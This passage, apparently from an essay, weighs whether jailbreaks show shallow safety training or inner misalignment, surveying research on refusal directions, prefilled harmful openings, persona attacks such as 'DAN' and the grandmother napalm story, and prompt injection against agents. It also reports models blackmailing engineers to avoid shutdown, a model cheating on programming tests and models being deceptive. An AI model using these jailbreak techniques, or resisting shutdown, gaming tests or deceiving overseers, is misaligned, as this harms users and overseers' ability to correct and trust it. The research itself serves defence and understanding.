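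Account checks don't reach an attacker who hides instructions in content the model reads, because the account belongs to the victim. A passport check would confirm the victim's identity, and a ban would punish them for having been attacked. Monitoring can still help, since a classifier can examine incoming content for hidden instructions. But the October 2025 study of 12 defences found that attackers who tailor their methods to such a defence can usually get past it.

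These attacks are harder because someone who plants instructions on a website often can't see how the agent responds, and adaptive attacks need that feedback. An attacker can get around this by practising on a private copy of the same agent. The replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that the finished attack would often work on other people's agents if they run on the same model, so the attacker could use it on thousands of people.

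Fixes come too late for people whose agents have already read the planted text. When an agent sends money or data to an attacker, the harm is immediate. With bioweapons, months of laboratory work may separate the harmful answer from the harm, which gives the authorities time to intervene.

People who hold the progress reading can reply that this is a problem for ordinary security engineering. A developer can limit which files an agent may open, keep it from sending data to unfamiliar addresses, or require the user to approve every payment. These measures don't depend on the model resisting every trick, and they fit the advice of Narayanan and colleagues to put defences outside the model. But they also limit how much work people can hand over, since an agent that must ask before each important action saves less time. The remaining weakness in agents therefore matters even when nobody is trying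 to cause a catastrophe, and it matters more as people want to give them more access.

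## What it means to call safety training shallow

The shallow-patch reading depends on the word "shallow", which researchers use in at least four ways. Some mean that the first few words of a model's answer determine whether it refuses. Others mean that a small part of the network's internal activity controls refusal, or that a little further training removes it. A fourth meaning, closest to the everyday one, is that refusal is a habit with no reasons behind it.

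Each of these claims needs its own test, because any of them can be true while the others are false. A refusal in the first three words may be based on good reasons, and a mindless habit of refusing could involve the whole network.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The opening words settle refusal | A compliant opening is enough to produce the rest of a harmful answer | The model turns back partway through a harmful answer |
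| A small part of the network's activity controls refusal | Removing that part ends refusal and leaves other abilities intact | Refusal survives, or other abilities suffer |
| Further training easily undoes refusal | A few examples remove it, while other trained habits last | Refusal lasts as long as other trained habits |
| Refusal is a habit without reasons | Irrelevant wording changes the decision and relevant facts don't | The decision follows the relevant facts, even in unfamiliar situations |

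### The opening words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to find where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They compared two open chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models, which had only been pretrained.

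The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. They gave a chat model and its base model the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

D(k) = D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

= Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ].

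Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, π is the probability a model assigns to a token, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had changed how the models began their answers but had little effect on how they would continue a harmful answer once it had started.

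Such a model can still look safe because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening to one in a million but leaves the probability of the rest close to 1. The model will almost never give the harmful answer when it writes its own opening, but will nearly always finish it if something else supplies the opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model gave harmful answers to 42.1 per cent of requests, rising to 57.0 per cent with 40 tokens.

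The effect also works in reverse. The Llama base model answered 68.6 per cent of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1 per cent when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining that text which opens with an apology seldom goes on to give what was requested. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow refusal to language models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written.

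Ordinary training does little to correct the problem. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful openings, so training has little chance to penalise what follows them.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples and trained the Llama chat model on them. The training used 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the cases the model had to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded before and after this training.

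| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed settings for choosing the next token | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness and nearly eliminated its weakness to attacks that supply the opening of its response. It only halved the success of attacks that use optimised text, so part of the model's weakness to those attacks must come from something other than the depth of refusal.

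Newer methods also reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of training with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before answering. The effect of the training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. After that token, the trained and untrained versions converge again, so the decision still happens in one place, but it comes later and draws on more information.

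The damaging part of the 2024 finding is that the models didn't recover from a bad start, and the later work suggests that developers can train them to. Deciding early whether to refuse isn't a fault in itself, since a person asked for a nerve-agent recipe would also refuse immediately.

### When reasoning models decide

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should give them time to think about a request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether four open reasoning models use that time. The researchers trained a simple detector to predict a model's final decision from its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The detector was right 76 to 88 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The word the model wrote at that point was almost no help in predicting the decision.

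Once the first fifth of the reasoning was in place, repeated runs nearly always ended in the same decision. In 15 to 34 per cent of runs the reasoning shifted at least once, for example from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards help, but 71 to 92 per cent of those shifts had no significant effect on the answer. Switching reasoning on made some models refuse more and others less, but it made none of them better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

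Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, find that reasoning plays a larger role in the decision to refuse. They had four models produce five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each line. Answers from the same line agreed with one another much more than answers from different lines, so the reasoning influences the decision. The two results are consistent if most requests are clear-cut and the reasoning matters mainly for the rest.

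Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning. One model, which had no documented safety training of its own, had learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it would refuse or comply. For a request about identity theft, it refused in all 15 runs that began by noting that someone was asking for this, and complied in almost every run that began by trying to work out how a person might do it. The outcome was settled more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about written safety policies.

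According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), some poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong internal signal to refuse through most of their reasoning, then lose it in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models show little or no drop in this signal.

So the claim about opening words holds in a modified form for reasoning models. They often commit early, but within their reasoning, and how early depends on their training. This evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones, because outside researchers can't inspect the internal activity of a product such as Fable 5.

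### One direction in the network's activity

We can picture a model's activations at any one step as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these points over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then took the direction from one average to the other. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one such direction that largely controlled refusal.

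Erasing a model's activity along this direction stopped it from refusing most harmful requests and left nearly all its other abilities intact. Adding activity along the direction made the model refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Even in 2024, the direction didn't fully explain refusal. With it removed, the largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9 per cent of requests in one benchmark, but to only 4.4 per cent when it also received its developer's default instructions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions.

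Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests with missing information and of tasks that a model can't do. Each kind had its own direction in the model's internal activity, and some directions were almost at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. When the researchers broke the activity down into finer features, they found a core shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised features. A push along a single direction can therefore control refusal, even though refusal has a fairly rich internal structure.

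In reasoning models, refusal also depends on the written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that a small reasoning model always refused and pushed the model's activity away from refusal.

| Condition | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Push, with the original reasoning kept | 39% |
| Push, with no reasoning | 70% |
| Push, with new reasoning written under it | 94% |
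| No push, but with the reasoning written under it | 48% |

The original reasoning helped maintain the refusal, and the altered reasoning alone could undo it about half the time. The experiment covers only one model, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found something similar in four. Erasing a single direction made those models more compliant, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent. Either refusal is more entangled with these models' other abilities, or the researchers haven't yet found the right direction to remove.

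Single directions also control traits other than refusal. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for truth, humour and sentiment. If control by a single direction made a trait shallow, a model's ability to recognise a favourable film review would be shallow too.

### Refusal that further training undoes

Qi and colleagues also trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of test requests. This rose to 22.4 per cent after two updates to its weights, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The training changed the first few tokens of the model's answers more than later ones.

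Training on harmless data can also weaken refusal. After the same model learned to summarise conversations, it answered 23.4 per cent of harmful requests, though a Gemma model given the same task hardly changed. Qi and colleagues greatly reduced both problems with a training rule that keeps the probabilities of a response's first five tokens close to their original values. Under this rule, training on the 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests answered to only 4.6 per cent. The rule protects a model only when the developer runs the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

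These results confirm that a little training can undo refusal in such models, but they don't show that refusal is unusually fragile. Testing that would require training away an unrelated behavior, such as a polite tone, and comparing how many updates each takes. Retraining also isn't a jailbreak, because it changes the model rather than the input. In practice, it matters for open-weight models and for companies that let customers retrain a model.

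*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to accept harmful requests stopped it from refusing them but had very little effect on its internal judgement of whether they were harmful.

### Habit without reasons

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Millière gives the fullest argument that refusal is a mere habit. The paper starts from the norms developers try to instil, chiefly that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms sometimes conflict. If a student asks for practice arguing a hateful position before a school debate, the model can't fully help and also avoid producing hateful material.

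People face such conflicts too, and Millière uses a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross to describe how they can resolve them. A promise gives someone a reason to act, but a stronger reason, such as the chance to prevent a serious accident, can override it. To decide what to do all things considered, a person weighs the reasons that apply in the situation.

Millière argues that ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to weigh helping against avoiding harm. It rewards good answers to particular prompts, which strengthens one tendency to help and another to avoid harm. When a prompt brings the two into conflict, the model follows whichever one the wording activates more strongly. An attacker therefore only needs a story that makes helping seem more pressing, and can always write a new one after developers train against the last.

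Millière answers the objection that models simply fail to see through far-fetched stories. He says they can usually spot the implausibility when asked about it directly, and that the debate request would pose the same conflict if the student were real. He accepts that people fall for similar tricks, as when a caller claims to have an urgent deadline and talks an employee into bypassing security. But he thinks people resist better when they have time to reflect and when they have been trained.

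He thinks reasoning models still have the problem. In his tests, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Ri and colleagues found the same weak link between reasoning and decision on a much larger scale. In the identity-theft example, wording that should be irrelevant determined the outcome.

One-shot persuasion succeeded against Opus 4.8, which also fits the argument, since persuasion gives a request a respectable purpose. But it hardly ever worked on Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with Millière's view that existing methods are a "nonstarter" for preventing misuse.

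The weakest step in Millière's argument is inferring that models can't weigh norms from cases in which they weighed them badly. He doesn't draw that conclusion about the employee who falls for the urgent caller. To show that models lack the capacity, one would have to vary the facts of a case. If a model's answers changed with the severity of the harm and the credibility of the purpose, but not with irrelevant changes of wording, the model would be doing at least some weighing. We can't infer how often models do this from a few successful attacks.

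### Training that teaches reasons

Some developers now try to give models the reasons along with the rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document central to the training of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the document marks a move away from training the model to follow a simple list of principles.

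Anthropic has also proposed a stage between pretraining and the usual training on examples, in which the model reads many artificial documents about what its guidelines require and why. The stated goal is for the model to do "the right thing for the right reasons". The argument is that examples alone leave the lesson ambiguous. A model that refuses a hundred requests for poisons might have learned to avoid serious harm, or only to avoid certain words.

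Some evidence suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier finding that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses cut it to 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that imitated the test.

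That last result is the best sign that the lesson carries over to new situations, since advising somebody else is quite unlike facing a shutdown. But nobody in the blackmail test was searching for words that would make the model fail. The result is therefore evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but not about the worst case among them, which is what a jailbreaker looks for.

OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, addresses jailbreaks more directly. OpenAI first trains the model on examples to recall written safety policies and apply them in its reasoning, then trains it further using scores from a judge model that has access to the policies. Millière considers this promising but unproven. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained this way, blocked fewer legitimate requests and let fewer harmful ones through, but the most effective jailbreaks in one benchmark still succeeded 28 per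 cent of the time.

GPT-OSS-20B, which had the same kind of training, complied with the fewest harmful requests (26.5 per cent) of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, but it also refused the most harmless ones (44.9 per cent). A model that weighed reasons well should do well on both measures, so some of its safety looks like general caution. Ri and colleagues also tried six methods of training models to reason about safety. These mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. None consistently gave the written reasoning more influence over the decision, which suggests that it is easier to teach a model to write down reasons than to make it act on them.

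Teaching a model to weigh reasons also lets an attacker exploit it with false ones, a risk that Millière's argument doesn't address. For the most serious requests, a rule that holds whatever reasons the user gives may be safer than good judgement. Anthropic seems to accept this, since its constitution keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

### A small switch and a rich judgement

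A single direction in a model's activations might carry the signal to refuse, even if the judgement behind that signal draws on much of what the model knows. In the same way, cutting one wire will silence a smoke alarm, however good its sensor is. Whether the judgement does draw on that much depends on what happens inside the model before the signal.

Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the one for refusal. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though the same push makes a model refuse when the question is absent. According to the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the harmfulness direction also varies with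 the type of danger, while the refusal direction stays much the same. This is what one would expect if the model made a fairly detailed judgement of harm and then used it for a simple decision about whether to refuse.

A model can still represent a prompt as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. Some jailbreaks lowered the internal signal for refusal while the signal for harmfulness stayed high. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which caught 75 per cent of persuasive jailbreak prompts on one model, compared with 17.8 per cent for a separate, purpose-built classifier.

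Other jailbreaks keep the model from recognising that a request is harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack on small open models. Role-play prompts suppressed refusal but left the recognition of harm intact. Requests reworded by another model registered as harmless, and requests disguised as code suppressed both recognition and refusal. Recognition came back once the model began to write the harmful answer, strongly for the role-play and reworded requests and more weakly for the code, but by then the model was already committed to answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

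Chua and colleagues then trained two models to refuse when they recognised harm in the request or in their own answer. Average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. They tested the models only against standard attacks, not ones designed to defeat the new training.

A shallow refusal mechanism therefore doesn't imply that the model's judgement of harm is shallow. But a disposition to refuse requires that judgement to lead reliably to refusal, and in these models the link was often weak. Strengthening it should help most against role-play, where the model already recognises the harm, and least against disguised code, where the model recognises it late and only weakly. This recognition may come from pretraining alone, and whether a model that recognises harm and still complies has the wrong aims is a separate question.

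## Whether jailbreaks show that a model has not taken on the rule

A model that recognises a request as harmful and helps anyway seems to have learned the rule against helping without adopting it. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* calls this inner misalignment, in which a model learns from training to behave well but internally pursues a different objective, which shows when conditions change. In outer misalignment, training itself rewards the wrong behaviour.

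The post attributes jailbreaks to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but has learned the wrong goal. Suppose a program learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the far right of the level. It could learn to fetch the coin or to run right, and either would earn a perfect score in training. If someone then moves the coin, a program that learned to run right will skilfully run past it. If a program only stumbled around the new level, it would show a lack of ability, and we couldn't infer its goal from that.

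### The premises

The argument is limited to requests that are plainly wrong, such as asking for a nerve-agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital. The rule against helping with these is simple and common in human writing, and models are heavily trained to follow it. The model knows that such help is wrong, and developers badly want it to refuse. Yet models have complied when people translated a request into a rare language, put it in the past tense, encoded it, placed it inside a programming task or approached it over many turns. Anyone who understood the rule would recognize the same request in these forms, so the model must have learned something narrower that matches the rule only on inputs like those in its training.

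The rule is simple for the requests the post is about, but jailbreak tests usually include many others. In Franco's tests of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded far more often on requests about psychological manipulation than on requests about hacking. Filters probably explain part of that difference. But people can reasonably disagree about where advice on manipulation becomes harmful, so attacks that succeed on manipulation requests are weaker evidence of whether a model has taken on a simple rule.

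It is less certain whether the model knows that it is doing wrong. Grok 4.5 recognised nearly all of FAR.AI's harmful requests, but the requests were undisguised. A model can recognise a harmful request in plain form and miss it in disguise, as small open models did when the request looked like code.

The training signal is also less consistent than the argument requires. Raters don't reward nerve-agent recipes, but they do reward helpful answers to toxicology students, and companies train their models not to refuse needlessly. A model therefore learns when to refuse from some examples that favor answering and others that favor refusing. If it misjudges a harmful request that imitates legitimate chemistry, this inconsistency may be part of the reason. It doesn't explain failures on translated or past-tense requests, which look no more legitimate than the originals.

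The biggest step in the argument is inferring from the failure that the model has a different objective. In the video game, the program runs somewhere that nobody sent it. A jailbroken model does what the user asks, and doesn't seek out people who might want a recipe. Jailbreaks are therefore good evidence that a constraint is missing on some inputs, and weaker evidence that the model has a competing aim of its own. The post presents them as support for a central claim of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody can reliably aim a superintelligent system at a chosen goal. A missing constraint does support that claim, because developers tried to instill the constraint and failed, but it doesn't show what the model would pursue if nobody were steering it.

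### The optimists

The post argues against alignment by default, the view that capable models will converge on the human values in their training data and that alignment will get easier as models grow. It names Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike as sources of this optimism, though they don't all argue for the same thing.

According to Byrnes, Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent in their essay "AI is easy to control". *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical reply, quotes their argument that a society's values can't be very complex, because almost everyone shares and understands them and children learn them within a few years. It also quotes their claim that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

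According to the reply, a capable AI will easily learn what people value, but this won't make it care. The jailbreak argument relies on the same distinction between knowing a rule and adopting it. Yet people worried about extinction don't use jailbreaks as an argument, according to the same reply, so it is evidently possible to be pessimistic about future systems without thinking that jailbreaks reveal much.

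Belrose and Pope regard a jailbreak as another way of controlling a model. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks answers that the developer wanted a model that would, for example, never produce racist text whatever anyone typed. In his view, if a little adversarial pressure can make the model do so, the attacker, rather than the developer, has succeeded at alignment. Marks suspects that models keep some drives from pretraining, such as a drive to continue text in a plausible way, and counts removing them as part of alignment.

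Both sides agree on what happens but disagree about whose wishes should define alignment. Marks has the better answer to the narrower question of whether the model has taken on the developer's rule, since someone who has adopted a rule doesn't drop it when the latest person to speak wants them to.

Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic for other reasons. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to check than to do, so people could hand over much of that research to AI. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but he also lists worrying signs in early reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his warning that a solvable problem still takes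 work to solve. Someone who expects alignment to take years of work has no reason to expect models to resist jailbreaks by default, so jailbreaks count against Leike's view much less than the post suggests.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, still describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Anyone who holds both views must think either that jailbreaks have little to do with alignment or that an aligned model can still be vulnerable to them.

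### Models that attackers deceive

A decent person can do terrible things when someone lies to them. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have told him that the battle is a simulation. The boy's values are sound, but he acts on a false belief. The same might be true of a model that breaks a rule because it believes a clever story.

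Another commenter replies that most jailbreaks aren't like this. We would call someone unethical if they knew murder was wrong but were talked into it without threats or rewards. In the commenter's view, a model that knows it is giving out a dangerous recipe is in the same position.

A third participant defends the model by citing an old jailbreak in which a user claims that their late grandmother used to sing them the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would comfort a grieving person and harm nobody. The participant argues that the model is a "sucker" that reasons acceptably from a false premise, and that it hasn't lost its values. They add that such a story could work only on a model that had absorbed some morality, because it works by supplying moral reasons.

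That last point is plausible but not conclusive. A model could have learned only that sympathetic stories usually come before helpful answers. It would then comply with the grandmother story without weighing any reasons.

The defence also gets weaker as the stakes rise. A pharmacist who gave strong opioids to everyone with a sad story could not plead ignorance for long, because someone who cares about the harm checks the story, or refuses when they can't. A model can rarely check a story, and its training data contain many accounts of people lying to chatbots. A model that gives out a face cream recipe because it believed an absurd story is merely gullible, but if the recipe is for a nerve agent, its gullibility is some evidence that it doesn't care enough about the result.

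Many jailbreaks involve no story. Requests in the past tense or in a rare language assert nothing false about the user's purpose, and neither do the strings of apparent nonsense that automated searches produce. One commenter recalls that GPT-4 once responded to a long run of a repeated letter by continuing arbitrary text, as a model with no safety training would. Even jailbreaks that tell a story may rely partly on their exact wording, since a commenter reports that paraphrasing often makes them much less effective, whereas a person who believed the story would also believe a paraphrase of it.

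The commenters also disagree about how common each kind is. One points out that collections of jailbreaks from real use could answer the question, but neither side checked them. The deception objection rules out some jailbreaks as evidence for inner misalignment, but not those that change only the form of a request.

### Models that play another character

Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a different character. A well-known early example asked for "DAN", who can "Do Anything Now". One commenter argues that a language model can simulate many characters, each with its own values, and that the helpful assistant is only the default. On this view, when a user asks for DAN, a different character answers, and the assistant's values haven't changed. Alignment would then be a property of each character, and it would be a mistake to ask whether the model as a whole is aligned.

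Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's average activity as the ordinary assistant. This gave a direction in the model's activity, the Assistant Axis, along which the model's position shows how close it is to its default character.

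The researchers next tried 1,100 jailbreaks in which the prompt assigns the model a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received the question alone. Pushing a model's activity towards the assistant end of the axis greatly reduced the harmful answers. The model usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, such as suggesting a boycott when asked about sabotage. So the default character seems to include something broader than a habit of refusing.

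A gentler intervention, activation capping, acts only when the model has moved too far from its default character. It changes the activity h at a layer of the network by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is a minimum. If the position is above τ, nothing happens. If it is below, the rule moves it up to τ. Lu and colleagues applied this at several layers of two of the models, which reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

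These results partly support the persona objection. The same model is much safer near its default character, so a jailbreak that pulls it away is weak evidence of how the default character would behave. But capping left more than 40 per cent of the harmful answers. Perhaps it didn't fully restore the default character, or perhaps that character sometimes complies with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues also used a fixed set of jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show how well capping would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

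Harmfulness also depends on more than distance from the assistant. When one of the models, Qwen 3, had played a role and then received a harmful question, its position on the axis was only moderately correlated with how often it gave a harmful answer (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The demon role was more harmful than the angel role, although the two are about equally far from the assistant.

The LessWrong post accepts that it makes more sense to speak of a character's alignment, but replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters. On this view, alignment by default predicts that developers can easily train an aligned character and that they can easily make it dominant, even against realistic attacks. The post considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction and only weak evidence against the first.

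This is much weaker than the post's original claim that the model never took on the rule, and it fits the evidence better. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default character. Even without an attacker, the models drifted away from it in simulated conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, though not when helping with code. In one case, Llama 3.3 gradually drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Good values in the default character would not help a real user in that position.

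### The comparison with image classifiers

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that an image classifier labels correctly with 88 per cent confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. The classifier has no aims, so bad aims can't explain its mistake. In a discussion of *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, someone lists similar failures, including prompt injection and superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies. Another participant replies that none of these is misalignment, except arguably prompt injection. If jailbreaks are the same kind of failure as the mislabelled cat, they don't show misalignment either.

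The LessWrong post responds to this objection in a footnote, saying that it doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. An altered picture misleads an image classifier about what the picture shows. Some jailbreaks mislead a model in much the same way, by rewording a harmful request so that the model registers it as harmless. Role-play prompts are different, because small open models still recognize the request as harmful but no longer refuse it.

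Someone could extend the comparison to cover those cases too. The network also learned the step from recognising harm to refusing, and an unusual input might disrupt that step just as altered pixels disrupt the labelling of a cat. A model that knows the rule and breaks it would then have a robustness failure at a later stage of the computation. This seems to me to describe the mechanism in some attacks correctly, but it concedes much of what the objection was meant to defend. If a model's knowledge of harm doesn't reliably control what it does, the post's claim that the model hasn't internalised the rule is fair, whatever the cause.

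The comparison also fits strings of optimised nonsense better than it fits requests reworded in the past tense. People can't see the difference between the two pictures of the cat, so the error shows that the classifier relies on features we don't notice. But anyone can see that a request is in the past tense, and no competent reader would think this made it safe.

Carlini himself draws a lesson about how hard the problem is, not about a model's aims. He says researchers wrote over 9,000 papers on the image problem in ten years and made very little progress. They kept publishing defences that didn't work, even though anyone with the classifier can search for weaknesses automatically by adjusting the picture in whichever direction increases the error. He demonstrates this on a defence from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92 per cent accurate on ordinary images, but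 changing one character in the researchers' own attack code cut its accuracy under attack to 5 per cent.

Language models could be easier to defend than image models, because text offers far fewer possible inputs than an image with a million continuously adjustable values, but Carlini expects their defences to be harder to evaluate. He can evaluate an image defence in two days, and thinks nobody knows how to do the same for a language model, partly because there is no formula for deciding exactly when an answer has explained how to build a bomb. He advises alignment researchers to avoid problems that also require solving adversarial examples. Someone who holds the progress reading could answer that giving a model good aims doesn't require solving adversarial examples, because a model can have good aims without being perfectly robust.

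### Whether alignment has an adversary

Pope argues for this separation. He accepts that some users will attack a model after its release, but claims that the part of alignment concerned with training good values usually has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will move to the remaining 1 per cent. He considers a training method that produces good values 99 per cent of the time close to a full solution, because nothing in the training process searches for the exceptions.

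Pope also argues that a system can have good values without being perfectly robust. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He judges a system's values by whether it moves towards or away from the situations that would corrupt it. Most people avoid situations where they would be tortured into wrongdoing, and he points out that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own jailbreaks.

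The comparison with torture fits some jailbreaks badly. We excuse people who act under torture because the pressure is overwhelming, but putting a request in the past tense applies no pressure. Someone who gave out a nerve-agent recipe because of that rewording would not seem like a person with good values under strain. Pope's general point still holds, because the existence of an input that produces bad behavior proves little about anyone's values. How extreme the input has to be is much better evidence.

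Carlini gives another reason to care about attackers even when nobody expects an attack. Their attempts provide an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is very unlikely to deceive them by chance. But an attacker who succeeds may have found an input that would never come up in ordinary use, so adaptive success gives only an upper limit on how badly the model might behave unprovoked.

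How far below that limit ordinary behaviour lies is a question for measurement, and Lu and colleagues supply part of the answer. Their models went wrong in emotional conversations of a kind that people really have, with nobody looking for a weakness. Rare failures also add up at scale. If one in a million ordinary conversations led a model into such a state, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have a hundred of these failures daily. Pope's 99 per cent also has to refer to the share of training runs that succeed, not the share of situations in which one model behaves well. A model that behaved well in only 99 per cent of situations would be far from a full solution, with or without an adversary. (A capable AI with bad aims could itself become the adversary, as Pope acknowledges.)

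### What the impossibility theorem proves

Some people argue that jailbreaks are mathematically inevitable, citing *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). If they are right, the failure to eliminate jailbreaks would be weaker evidence about any particular model's aims, because even a model with an excellent default character could be jailbroken.

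The theorem treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α very small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour.

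A prompt s changes the balance between the components. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is now drawing on the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Text that is much more likely to come from the bad component than from the good one therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. The theorem assumes that the components remain distinguishable, so that on average each sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some amount β. It also assumes that the average score of the bad component never rises above a negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or lower, and its length in sentences is at most about

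(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

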